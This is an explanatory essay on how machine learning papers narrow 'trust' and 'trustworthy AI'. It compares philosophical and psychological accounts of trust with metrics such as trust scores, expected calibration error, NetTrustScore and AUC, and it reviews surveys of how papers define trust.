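# How machine learning papers narrow the meaning of trustworthy AI

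## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers, companies and governments use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people would be right to depend on. Machine learning papers that use the phrase usually have to turn it into a number. Some measure how confident a model is in its answers, some how often people accept its output, and some its scores on a collection of tests. Philosophers and psychologists, who mostly study trust between people, mean more by "trust" than any of these measures covers.

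Suppose a doctor photographs a mole, and a diagnostic model labels it "melanoma" or "benign". In the developer's tests, the model's labels were correct 95% of the time. What would have to be true for her to trust the model, and what would make her trust deserved?

### The attitude, the property and the act

The 95% figure describes the software and doesn't show whether the doctor trusts it. She may never have read the figure, or may not have believed it. Trust is an attitude of one party (the trustor) towards another (the trustee), usually about some task, and it involves accepting vulnerability to what the trustee does. When the output is "benign" and the doctor sends the patient home, a missed cancer may kill the patient and end the doctor's career. If she trusts the model, she is willing to accept that risk.

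Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties that make a trustee deserve trust. The entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, and also separates justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified when the trustor has good evidence for it, and well-grounded when the trustee really is trustworthy. Either can occur without the other. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, give the example of forged performance reports. A person who believes the reports in good faith has justified trust in something that does not deserve it. Conversely, if a doctor trusts an excellent model because she likes the maker's logo, her trust is well-grounded but not justified.

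Accuracy is surely one of the properties that make a diagnostic model trustworthy, but how much accuracy is enough depends on the person judging it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, suppose that the standard is "better than I would do alone". A novice might reasonably accept a model that is right 85% of the time, while an expert would require 95%. They also imagine a model that classifies melanoma correctly 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a light-skinned person and a dark-skinned person both require 90%, the model meets only the first person's standard. An overall figure can hide this difference. If 95 of every 100 test photographs show light skin, the model's overall accuracy is about 94%. Schlicker and colleagues therefore treat trustworthiness as a match between a system's characteristics and a trustor's standards,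 rather than as a property of the system alone.

The doctor cannot observe that match directly. She has only an impression of it, called perceived trustworthiness, which is how trustworthy the trustor takes the trustee to be. People form this impression from cues such as an accuracy figure in the manual, a colleague's remark or the look of the interface, and some cues are unrelated to how well the system works.

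So the impression can be wrong in either direction. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked lay readers to judge answers to medical questions from an online health platform. Four physicians had first graded 150 AI-generated answers and put 44% of them in a low-accuracy group. Readers who did not know where an answer came from rated the low-accuracy ones about as valid and trustworthy as answers written by doctors. However, the low-accuracy group included answers that the physicians had mostly marked "maybe", and the doctors' answers were short forum replies, some of them badly spelled, so the study does not show that people prefer bad advice from software to a proper consultation. The opposite error is also common. Schlicker and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have watched a system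 fail then underrate it.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers use "trustworthiness" for both a property of a system and people's impression of the system. When a paper reports a "more trustworthy" system, either the software or people's opinion of it may have improved.

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will perform as needed, whatever one's attitude towards it. On the philosopher Richard Holton's account, which the Stanford entry follows, a person can rely on something she doubts will work, as long as she plans on its working. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may rely on a system they trust little when they have no alternative. For example, a doctor on a night shift with no dermatologist to call may rely on a model she distrusts. She may also trust a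 model fully and never use it, because the hospital has not bought it or because she will not take even a small risk with a patient's life.

There is evidence that people's stated trust in AI can differ from their reliance on it, though some of this evidence is less clear than it first looks. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, reviewed 21 fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. The clinicians reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about three quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of 748 (50%). Someone who saw only the trust ratings could conclude that the clinicians recognised bad advice, and miss that they accepted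 half of it. But acceptance also tracked quality to a degree, since the clinicians accepted 568 of the 680 right recommendations (about 84%), and an average gap in trust does not show that any particular clinician distrusted the advice she took. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case, a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but shifted their own judgements by a similar amount after hearing from either.

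Behaviour on its own is just as hard to interpret. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Ten correct suggestions are weak evidence of reliability, so any trust these readers had may have been partly justified, but it was not well-grounded, because the later suggestions were so often wrong. The ratings also don't show how many of the radiologists trusted the system rather than merely relying on it because it was available.

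Trust is also relative to a task. The political theorist Russell Hardin described it as a three-place relation, "A trusts B to do X", and X is easy to leave out. If 5 moles in 100 are melanomas, a program that always returns "benign" is right 95% of the time. A doctor could trust it to be right about most moles, but it would be reckless to trust it to catch cancer. People do seem to distinguish between tasks when asked. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI in general, but more trusted healthcare AI than generative AI or AI for managing staff. They conclude that the question "Do people trust AI?" is incomplete, and that the complete question is "Trust which AI to do what?"

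### What trust rests on

Much of the psychological work on trust in AI starts from a theory about workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. The willingness has to come from an expectation that the other will do some particular thing that matters to the trustor, and it has to hold whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. They proposed three grounds for it:

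- Ability is the skill and competence to get something done within a specific domain. A brilliant analyst may be hopeless with customers.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do good to her in particular, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee sticks to a set of principles that she finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, because a person can be consistently selfish.

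All three are perceptions, so in the terms above, Mayer and colleagues' factors of trustworthiness are factors of perceived trustworthiness. They can also vary separately. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor who is highly able and whose integrity nobody doubts. If the mentor has no attachment to the employee, the employee still might not confess a serious mistake, because the mentor might use the information for the company's benefit.

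For the diagnostic model, the 95% speaks to ability and to nothing else. Suppose that its maker earns a fee on every biopsy and has set the threshold for "melanoma" low. Or suppose that the maker knew about the weaker results on dark skin and left them out of the manual. The overall accuracy could be 95% in both cases, and a doctor who found out would have good reason to trust the product less. (Here the benevolence and integrity in question are the company's. Whether software could have either is a matter of dispute.)

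Mayer and colleagues also insisted that trust is more than prediction. Employees can predict that a boss will punish anyone who brings bad news, but this gives them no reason to trust him with it. Nor does every risk involve trust. A farmer who plants a crop takes a chance on the rain but does not trust the weather, because the weather is not a party he can make himself vulnerable to. Some philosophers hold that AI, like the weather, is not the kind of thing people can trust.

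Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase of Katherine Hawley's quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The extra factor is meant to explain why broken trust can be a betrayal and not only a disappointment. An alarm clock that fails may disappoint its owner, but a friend who promises to wake her and does not bother has betrayed her. Philosophers disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier took it to be the trustee's goodwill, while Hawley, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains, took it to be a commitment on the trustee's part.

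*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for the view that trust is a kind of reliance, because reliance responds to practical reasons and trust does not. A shortage of dermatologists, for example, gives a doctor a reason to rely on a machine learning model but no reason to trust it. If trust were a kind of reliance, one would expect the same reasons to bear on both.

Mayer and colleagues treat trust as a willingness and the risky act as a separate step, so their account easily fits a doctor who trusts a model but never uses it. She fits less easily into an account on which trusting already involves relying. The psychologists' distinction is more useful for reading empirical papers, because a questionnaire can record a willingness and a log file can record an act, and the two often differ.

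### How a measure narrows the idea

Nobody can observe trust or trustworthiness directly. Schlicker and colleagues compare them to intelligence, which psychologists define, argue about and then estimate with written tests. Researchers operationalise a concept when they choose an observable quantity to stand for it. Choudhury and colleagues operationalised trust as the average of three ratings from 1 to 7, which covered how much the clinician trusted the recommendation, how transparent she found it and how likely she was to act on it. Only the first rating mentions trust by name, while the other two concern a perceived property of the advice and an intended action. The three ratings were closely correlated, which is desirable in a scale, but the correlation does not show which of the three things the scale is tracking.

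Every operationalisation of a concept leaves something out, which is acceptable if the result is given a correspondingly narrower name. Often the result keeps the broader name, and the concept then narrows in one of three ways.

A developer may treat one part of trustworthiness as the whole. Suppose a developer finds that a diagnostic model is 95% accurate and calls it trustworthy. The developer has considered only ability, one of the three grounds that Mayer and colleagues proposed, and has measured ability only by average accuracy.

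A paper may substitute trust, which is an attitude of the trustor, for trustworthiness, which is a property of the trustee. For example, a developer might survey doctors, find that they rate a model highly, and describe it as trustworthy. By this standard, the low-accuracy medical answers in the experiment by Shekar and colleagues would have done about as well as the doctors' answers.

Papers may also treat an effect of trust as trust itself. For example, a developer might count how often doctors accept a system's output and report the count as their trust in it. Baltes and colleagues found that some software engineering papers measure trust by how often programmers accept AI-generated code, even though many programmers use these tools while doubting their accuracy. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person takes a risk on someone when her level of trust exceeds the risk she perceives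 in the situation, so an acceptance shows at most that trust was greater than perceived risk. If the hospital has a second doctor check every "benign" result, doctors perceive less risk and accept more results, and a researcher who equates acceptance with trust will report a rise in trust that did not happen. Mayer and colleagues were already complaining in 1995 that their field confused trust with its causes and outcomes.

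What parts of the fuller idea of trust do machine learning papers leave out when they use "trust" and "trustworthy" to mean one measurable thing, and when does the omission matter? Which aspects of trust go unmeasured in alignment evaluations, the tests of whether an AI system behaves as its developers or users intend?

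## What reviews of published papers found

Several groups of researchers have counted how often papers use "trust" and related words. A few have also read the papers to see whether they define these words and what they measure.

The largest count covers AI research as a whole. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) searched the titles and abstracts of about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms. The terms came, with small changes, from a framework for trustworthy AI by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. About 14% of the papers (322,209) contained at least one term. In 2021, "reliability" appeared in 14,812 titles or abstracts, about 54 times as many as "accountability" (276). Robustness, safety, security and bias were also common, while resilience, transparency, fairness and explainability were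 rare.

Governments' priorities differ from those in the research papers. Toney-Wails and colleagues also read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms came up consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Four of these are among the five rarest in the research papers.

One explanation is that researchers prefer properties they can test on a model by itself. A researcher can test robustness with only a model and some altered inputs. Accountability also involves people, because somebody has to answer for the harm when a model fails. The counts support this explanation less strongly than they appear to.

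### What a keyword count misses

A paper can use a word like "bias" in its abstract without being about trustworthy AI. To see how often this happens, Toney-Wails and colleagues reviewed the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term, 650 in all. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense. Some referred to inductive bias, the assumptions that let a learning algorithm generalise beyond its training examples. Others referred to the "weights and biases" of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. About a third concerned racial or gender bias. About a third of the "reliability" papers were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. One "resilience" paper was about pigs, and some "security" papers mentioned food security as a reason to monitor crops.

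Even this sorting is rough. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes researchers as evenly split between the technical and social senses of "bias" in a brief on the same 322,209 papers. By either figure, counting "bias" papers would greatly overstate how much researchers care about discrimination.

The gap between reliability and accountability is probably real all the same. If a third of the 14,812 "reliability" papers are about tunnel-boring machines and the like, roughly 9,900 remain, which is still about 36 times the number for accountability. (This assumes that highly cited papers resemble the rest, which they may not.)

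Word counts also miss papers that discuss a topic in other terms. A paper about who should answer for a wrong diagnosis might use "liability" or "responsibility" and never "accountability". Some words are common because they belong to the field's ordinary vocabulary. CSET suggests that reliability and robustness appear so often partly because AI researchers generally expect to see them as evaluation metrics. Most importantly, a count doesn't show what an author means by "trust", so someone has to read the papers to find out.

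### How many papers define trust

Baltes and colleagues collected 2,670 software engineering papers published from 2022 to 2024 in five leading conferences and journals. Only 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one used an established model, Lee and See's 2004 model of trust in automation. Established models of trust were much more common in neighbouring fields. In information systems, which studies how organisations use computers, 20 of 24 research papers used one. In human-computer interaction, 13 of 24 did.

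The comparison is a little unfair to software engineers because the papers were chosen differently. Baltes and colleagues found the papers from the other two fields among the top results of Google Scholar searches for trust, so trust was probably their main subject. The 58 software engineering papers only had to contain the word, and in at least one of them trust was a side issue. However, the same kind of search for software engineering found 13 research papers, and only one built on a model related to that of Mayer and colleagues. The samples are small, but the gap is too large for the search method to explain.

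Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, found something similar when they looked only at language models in software engineering. They narrowed 4,472 search results to 18 relevant papers. Five of these defined trust, all with borrowed definitions. Four used Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, in which a person expects an agent to help her reach a goal when she is uncertain and vulnerable.

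Khati and colleagues think that software engineers need their own definitions of trust, while Baltes and colleagues want them to borrow the established models. Baltes and colleagues have the better case. A programmer who accepts code without checking it is vulnerable in much the same way as a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without checking it, and if every field invents its own definition, nobody can compare the results.

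Khati and colleagues also surveyed 25 people who use language models for programming, 40% of them students. When asked what trust in these tools meant, they most often mentioned code that works correctly. One suggested "the percentage of accurate code generated within an extended time frame of use". Sixty per cent struggled to distinguish trust from trustworthiness or saw no difference. The sample is tiny, but the answers suggest that researchers did not invent the narrow sense of the word, since some of the people they study also use it.

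The figures for language models more generally are harder to interpret. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) examined 68 papers with "trust" or a related word in the abstract, and credited 18 with an explicit or implicit definition. Some of the other 50 were behind a paywall and others used language models to study a different subject, so we can't conclude that the 50 were careless. The count of 18 is also generous, because the reviewers note in their table that the definition in four of these papers is not explicit or not formal, and another of the 18 objects to the term "trustworthy AI" because it can humanise AI.

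The broadest review, *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023), covers 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI, with a content analysis of the 128 most cited. Of those 128, 56 measured trust without applying any theoretical model of it, and only six explicitly derived their hypotheses from a theory of trust. Benk and colleagues ask whether "trust" has become simply a convenient word.

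The most cited study that Benk and colleagues reviewed, with more than 9,000 citations at the time, is a machine learning paper, *"Why Should I Trust You?"* by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016). It introduced LIME, a popular method for explaining a model's individual predictions. Despite its title, the paper does not define trust. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust a prediction, or observed which of several models they chose.

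A paper that leaves "trust" undefined doesn't necessarily use the word narrowly, since readers usually understand it in ordinary writing without a definition. But when researchers measure trust without defining it, the measure determines what the word means. In the LIME experiments, choosing one model over another counted as trusting it, although a person may choose the better of two models without trusting either.

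### What the papers measure

Papers on AI ethics might do better, since their authors are more likely to have thought about what trustworthiness involves. Mehrotra and colleagues searched two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, for papers from 2018 to 2025. They found 241 that mentioned trustworthiness and kept the 43 that engaged with it seriously.

The measures in these papers varied widely. Some researchers gave users a questionnaire or recorded how often a user's answer agreed with the system's. Others calculated the system's accuracy, interviewed people, or examined a company's ethical charter. Mehrotra and colleagues object, with good reason, that the field confuses measures of trust with measures of trustworthiness.

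Mehrotra and colleagues also report that 34 of the 43 papers included no explicit verification or validation. They define verification as objective evidence that a system has the properties its developers claim for it, and validation as such evidence from real-world use. The figure needs some adjustment, because about a third of the 43 papers made normative arguments and did not report empirical work, so many of them had nothing to verify. (One of the 43 is the keyword study by Toney-Wails and colleagues, which did not test an AI system.) But even if all the normative papers are among the 34, about 20 of the 29 or so empirical papers lacked any explicit check. The 43 were also probably better than average, because the review excluded papers that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it.

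The ethics papers also emphasised different properties. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 and reliability in only 3, roughly the reverse of what Toney-Wails and colleagues found in AI research as a whole. The two reviews used different methods, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but different research communities seem to favour different parts of trustworthiness rather than all reducing it to reliability.

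Benk and colleagues found that 88 of the 128 most cited studies of users measured trust only once, although a person's trust usually changes as she sees a system succeed and fail. In 35 studies, the researchers wrote their own questionnaire items, which makes results hard to compare. Human performance was the variable that researchers most often measured alongside trust. Benk and colleagues worry that trust could become one more performance metric for developers to optimise.

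### The case that researchers and governments agree

Toney-Wails and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from their own evidence. They find "broad agreement" between policy documents and research on what the terms mean, and think the two communities could settle the remaining differences. In the highly cited papers they reviewed, most authors who wrote about robustness, privacy or fairness used the term roughly as NIST defines it. The differences among governments were also modest. For example, Canada's policy describes fairness in terms of procedure, such as a person's right to be heard and to learn the reasons for a decision, while the other four countries put more weight on discrimination.

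A researcher who measures robustness and calls it robustness has not narrowed the meaning of trustworthy AI, and most of the 322,209 papers use specific words of this kind. Only 12% mention more than one of the 13 terms, as we would expect if researchers divide up the work, with some studying privacy and others safety. A paper narrows the meaning only when it calls a specific measure "trust" or "trustworthiness". In software engineering, at most about 2% of recent papers in the leading venues could do this in their titles or abstracts, since the other 98% do not mention trust there.

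But researchers and officials could agree about each characteristic of trustworthy AI and still share too narrow an idea of trustworthiness. The comparison by Toney-Wails and colleagues would show agreement even then, because it used NIST's definitions as the standard, and NIST defines trustworthy AI by its characteristics. Of the 50 highly cited papers that mentioned trust, 40 also mentioned another of the 13 terms, most often privacy, security or explainability. An author who treated trust as only a result of good explanations could easily pass this test. So could one who ignored benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues considered one of the three grounds of trust, because it is not among the terms.

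Researchers may use "fairness" and "privacy" consistently while remaining vague about "trust", so the positive conclusion is compatible with the criticisms made by Baltes, Benk, Mehrotra and their colleagues.

### Has the meaning become narrower?

Showing that the meaning of "trust" has narrowed would require comparing how similar papers from earlier and later years define and measure it. No review appears to have done this for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main general machine learning conferences. Two studies come fairly close, but neither examines definitions.

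In *An Interpretable Graph-based Mapping of Trustworthy Machine Learning Research* (2021), Derzsy, Majumdar and Malik analyzed 7,107 papers from a series that publishes the proceedings of ICML and other conferences, along with 221 papers from FAccT. They linked words that appeared in the same abstract and used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked words. Most of the words they had chosen as signs of fairness research fell into one cluster, and most of the privacy words fell into another. The stem of "trustworthy" was in neither. This is weak evidence against the idea that "trustworthy" had become a synonym for "fair" or "private" in machine learning. However, they pooled about five years of papers, so their map cannot show whether the use of the word changed over that time.

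In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tracked papers over time. They sorted all 144 papers in the proceedings of TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language technology, into six topics. A paper could belong to more than one topic or to none.

| Topic | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
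| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as a change in what "trust" means. In 2021 and 2022, researchers mostly asked whether people could audit a model's decisions. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they also asked whether a model's answers were reliable and, more recently, whether people can control what it does.

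If anything, the range of topics has grown. Three of the six topics had papers in 2021, and all six did in 2026. But the workshop grew from 8 papers to 41, and a larger workshop will usually cover more topics. The categories also limit what the table can show. Gupta and colleagues adapted five of them from existing benchmarks for language models and added explainability, so there is no category for users' attitudes or developers' motives. *The Cycle of Trust and Responsibility in Outsourced AI*, a 2022 paper about trust itself, does not fit easily into this scheme. Gupta and colleagues put it under "machine ethics and safety", and one of the two language models that helped with the sorting could not place it.

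They also compared the workshop's papers with 2,169 papers from four large conferences on language processing and found a similar mix of topics. They warn, though, that their results may not hold for NeurIPS or ICLR.

The other evidence about change over time is indirect and mixed. In Benk and colleagues' review, few studies cited Mayer and colleagues' model before 2012, but by 2021 it was the third most cited work. This is evidence against a steady retreat from the richer idea of trust, although Benk and colleagues complain that authors often cite such works in the introduction and make no further use of them. Mehrotra and colleagues found that, among AIES and FAccT papers that mention trustworthiness, the share concerned with ethics and norms has fallen, while explanations and accountability have become more common topics. This could be a sign of narrowing or just a change in fashion.

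Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues argue that researchers have "rebranded" AI ethics as trustworthiness. They base this on the keywords of 2,006 publications, in which "responsible AI" gave way to "trustworthiness" in 2025. Their data for 2025 stop in February, so the change may not last. If they are right, researchers now use "trustworthiness" for what older, broader terms used to cover, which would widen its meaning even as the discussion of ethics became more technical.

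The evidence that many papers use "trust" narrowly is much stronger than the evidence that its meaning has narrowed over time. Machine learning papers may never have given the word a richer meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues left it undefined in 2016, well before language models became popular.

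## Trust measured as model confidence

Two years after Ribeiro and colleagues left trust undefined, Jiang, Kim and colleagues at Google measured it as a ratio in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). They wanted to know which of a classifier's predictions to believe. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "melanoma" and "benign". It usually gives each category a number between 0 and 1, and the number for the category it picks is its confidence. Jiang and colleagues doubted that this confidence was the best guide to which predictions to believe, so they compared each prediction with examples that people had already labelled.

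### The trust score

Their method first discards the most isolated training examples in each category, which may be outliers. It then measures how far the new example lies from the examples that remain:

trust score = distance to the nearest other category ÷ distance to the predicted category

Suppose the model labels a mole "benign". The photograph lies 2 units from the nearest typical benign mole and 6 units from the nearest typical melanoma, so the score is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. If the model had labelled the same photograph "melanoma", the score would be 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33, and a doctor would have reason to look again.

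On small tabular datasets, high trust scores identified correct predictions, and low ones identified errors, more precisely than the classifier's own confidence did. This held for neural networks and for two simpler kinds of classifier. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate, and on images there was little or none. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. But even the best possible classifier can be wrong. If a melanoma looks just like a benign mole, the label "benign" may get a high trust score, and the mistake could be fatal.

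The trust score is therefore a warning of probable error. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) later made the link between trust and correctness explicit by training a model to produce a "trustworthiness score" whose ideal value is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. By this standard, a lucky guess should receive the highest trustworthiness score. Xiong and colleagues mention that other researchers call the same task "failure prediction" or "misclassification detection", and both names describe it better.

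### Expected calibration error

Confidence is more useful to a doctor if she can take the number at face value. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote that good confidence estimates help "to establish trustworthiness with the user". Their main measure was expected calibration error (ECE), which they took from earlier work. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

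ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model labels 100 moles. Its confidence is 0.95 for 60 of them, and 51 of those labels (85%) are correct. Its confidence is 0.65 for the other 40, and 26 of those (65%) are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were much more confident than they were accurate, unlike a small network from the 1990s. Dividing a network's raw scores by a single constant, a method called temperature scaling, mostly corrected this.

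ECE treats a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy the same at every confidence level. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) objects that some gaps matter far more than others. A model with a confidence of 0.55 and an accuracy of 0.50 is wrong 50% of the time instead of the 45% its confidence implies. A model with a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90 is wrong twice as often as its confidence implies. The paper also proves that a model can be almost certain of a wrong answer and still have an ECE below 1/N. This is a serious weakness in medicine, because doctors are least likely to check the answers a model is almost certain of.

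### NetTrustScore

Guo and colleagues treated calibration as something that helps users trust a model. In *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (2020), Wong, Wang and Hryniowski went further and proposed a single number, NetTrustScore, to measure the "overall trustworthiness" of a neural network.

Wong and colleagues began with a thought experiment in which an oracle who knows all the answers asks someone questions and observes how confidently that person replies. They assumed that we trust people less when they are confident but wrong, or right but hesitant. They cited psychology experiments in which participants thought less of overconfident people after learning how badly those people had performed.

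This already differs from trust as psychologists and philosophers describe it, because an oracle who knows every answer is not vulnerable to a wrong one and doesn't need to trust anybody. The experiments concern perceived trustworthiness, whereas Wong and colleagues wanted to measure a property of software.

The formula follows directly from the two assumptions. If C is the model's confidence in its answer, a right answer scores C and a wrong answer scores 1 − C. NetTrustScore is the average. Wong and colleagues calculated it for four networks on 2,500 photographs:

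| Network | Correct answers | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

The other columns are enough to reconstruct the score. For ResNet-50, 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × (1 − 0.565) comes to about 0.777, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

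NetTrustScore ranks the models in the same order as accuracy does. ResNet-50 comes first even though it is also the most confident when wrong, the behaviour that the thought experiment was supposed to penalise. Wong and colleagues noticed this and explained that overconfidence had narrowed ResNet-50's lead, but the penalty was small. If ResNet-50 had been only as confident in its errors as MobileNet-V2, its score would have been about 0.794, less than 0.02 higher.

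### Why NetTrustScore favours overconfidence

The small penalty is a symptom of a flaw in the formula. Suppose a model has probability p of being right about a question and gives its answer with confidence C. Its expected score is:

pC + (1 − p)(1 − C) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)C

If p is greater than 0.5, then 2p − 1 is positive, and the expected score rises steadily with C. The best strategy is to claim complete certainty. Here are the expected results for a model with a 75% chance of being right, alongside two other measures:

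| Confidence | NetTrustScore (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.90 | 0.700 | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

A model that is right 75% of the time scores 0.625 if it reports 75% confidence in every answer, and 0.75 if it reports 100%. A developer who used NetTrustScore to choose between these two models would give the doctor the one that always reports full confidence.

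The Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting that dates from 1950, does not have this flaw. It is the average of (C − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.75 gives an expected score of 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875, and any other confidence gives a higher, worse score. Statisticians call a measure "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. NetTrustScore is improper because, in its standard form, each answer scores 1 − |C − z|. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) used the absolute error |C − z| as its example of an improper rule 13 years before NetTrustScore was introduced.

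Wong and colleagues included adjustable exponents in their formula, and suggested that hospitals could raise the one for wrong answers to penalise overconfidence more heavily. A wrong answer would score (1 − C)² or (1 − C)³, for example. This does not solve the problem, because a completely certain answer still scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Its expected score is still p, and no other confidence does better when p is above 0.5. Averaging the logarithms of the scores would work, since the logarithmic rule is proper, but a single error made with complete certainty would send the average to minus infinity.

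The four networks had not necessarily exploited the formula, since Wong and colleagues tested ordinary networks that nobody had trained to do well on it. They also called their metrics "by no means perfect". But other researchers have used the score unchanged in medicine, where a measure that favours unwarranted certainty could do harm. *A deep learning model for burn depth classification using ultrasound imaging* (2022) uses the score to measure the trustworthiness of a model that grades burns. It also appears under the heading "Trustworthiness" in *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze* (2025).

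### Calibrated but uninformative

ECE does not favour overconfidence, but a model can get a perfect ECE without being much use. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 75 right, and gives its confidence as 0.75 every time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores don't distinguish the 25 wrong answers from the 75 right ones, so a doctor who wanted to find the errors would have to check all 100.

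Suppose another model also gets 75 answers right. It is certain of 50 answers, all of them correct. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.5, and half of those are correct. Its calibration error is also zero, but the doctor can find every error by checking only the 50 uncertain answers. The Brier score does differ, at 0.1875 for the first model and 0.125 for the second.

The missing quality is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC). As *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, this is the proportion of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The model that always assigns 0.75 confidence scores 0.5, no better than chance, while the other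 scores about 0.83.

AUC, by contrast, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not on how closely they match the model's accuracy. A model with a confidence of 0.99 in all its right answers and 0.98 in all its wrong ones would get a perfect 1. Neither measure is enough alone, since developers can improve one without changing the other. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes methods that lower a language model's confidence across all questions until it is close to the model's average accuracy. This reduces ECE, but the model gets no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

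### From philosophy to a ranking

Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, rejected the idea that calibration makes a model trustworthy. They cited the philosophers Annette Baier and Karen Jones and started from the formula "A trusts B to do X". To study trustworthiness rather than trust, they dropped A and asked whether "B is trustworthy to do X".

Vashistha and Farahi call a model "U-trustworthy" for a given set of goals if no other model could lead to better decisions, whichever of those goals the user has. The U stands for utility, a number for how good an outcome is. For many yes-or-no decisions, the user only needs to choose a threshold and act on every case above it. Vashistha and Farahi prove that a model is U-trustworthy for such decisions if it ranks cases correctly by risk, even if its probabilities are wrong. They therefore recommend measuring trustworthiness by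 AUC, which in their version is how often a model ranks a positive case, such as a melanoma, above a negative one.

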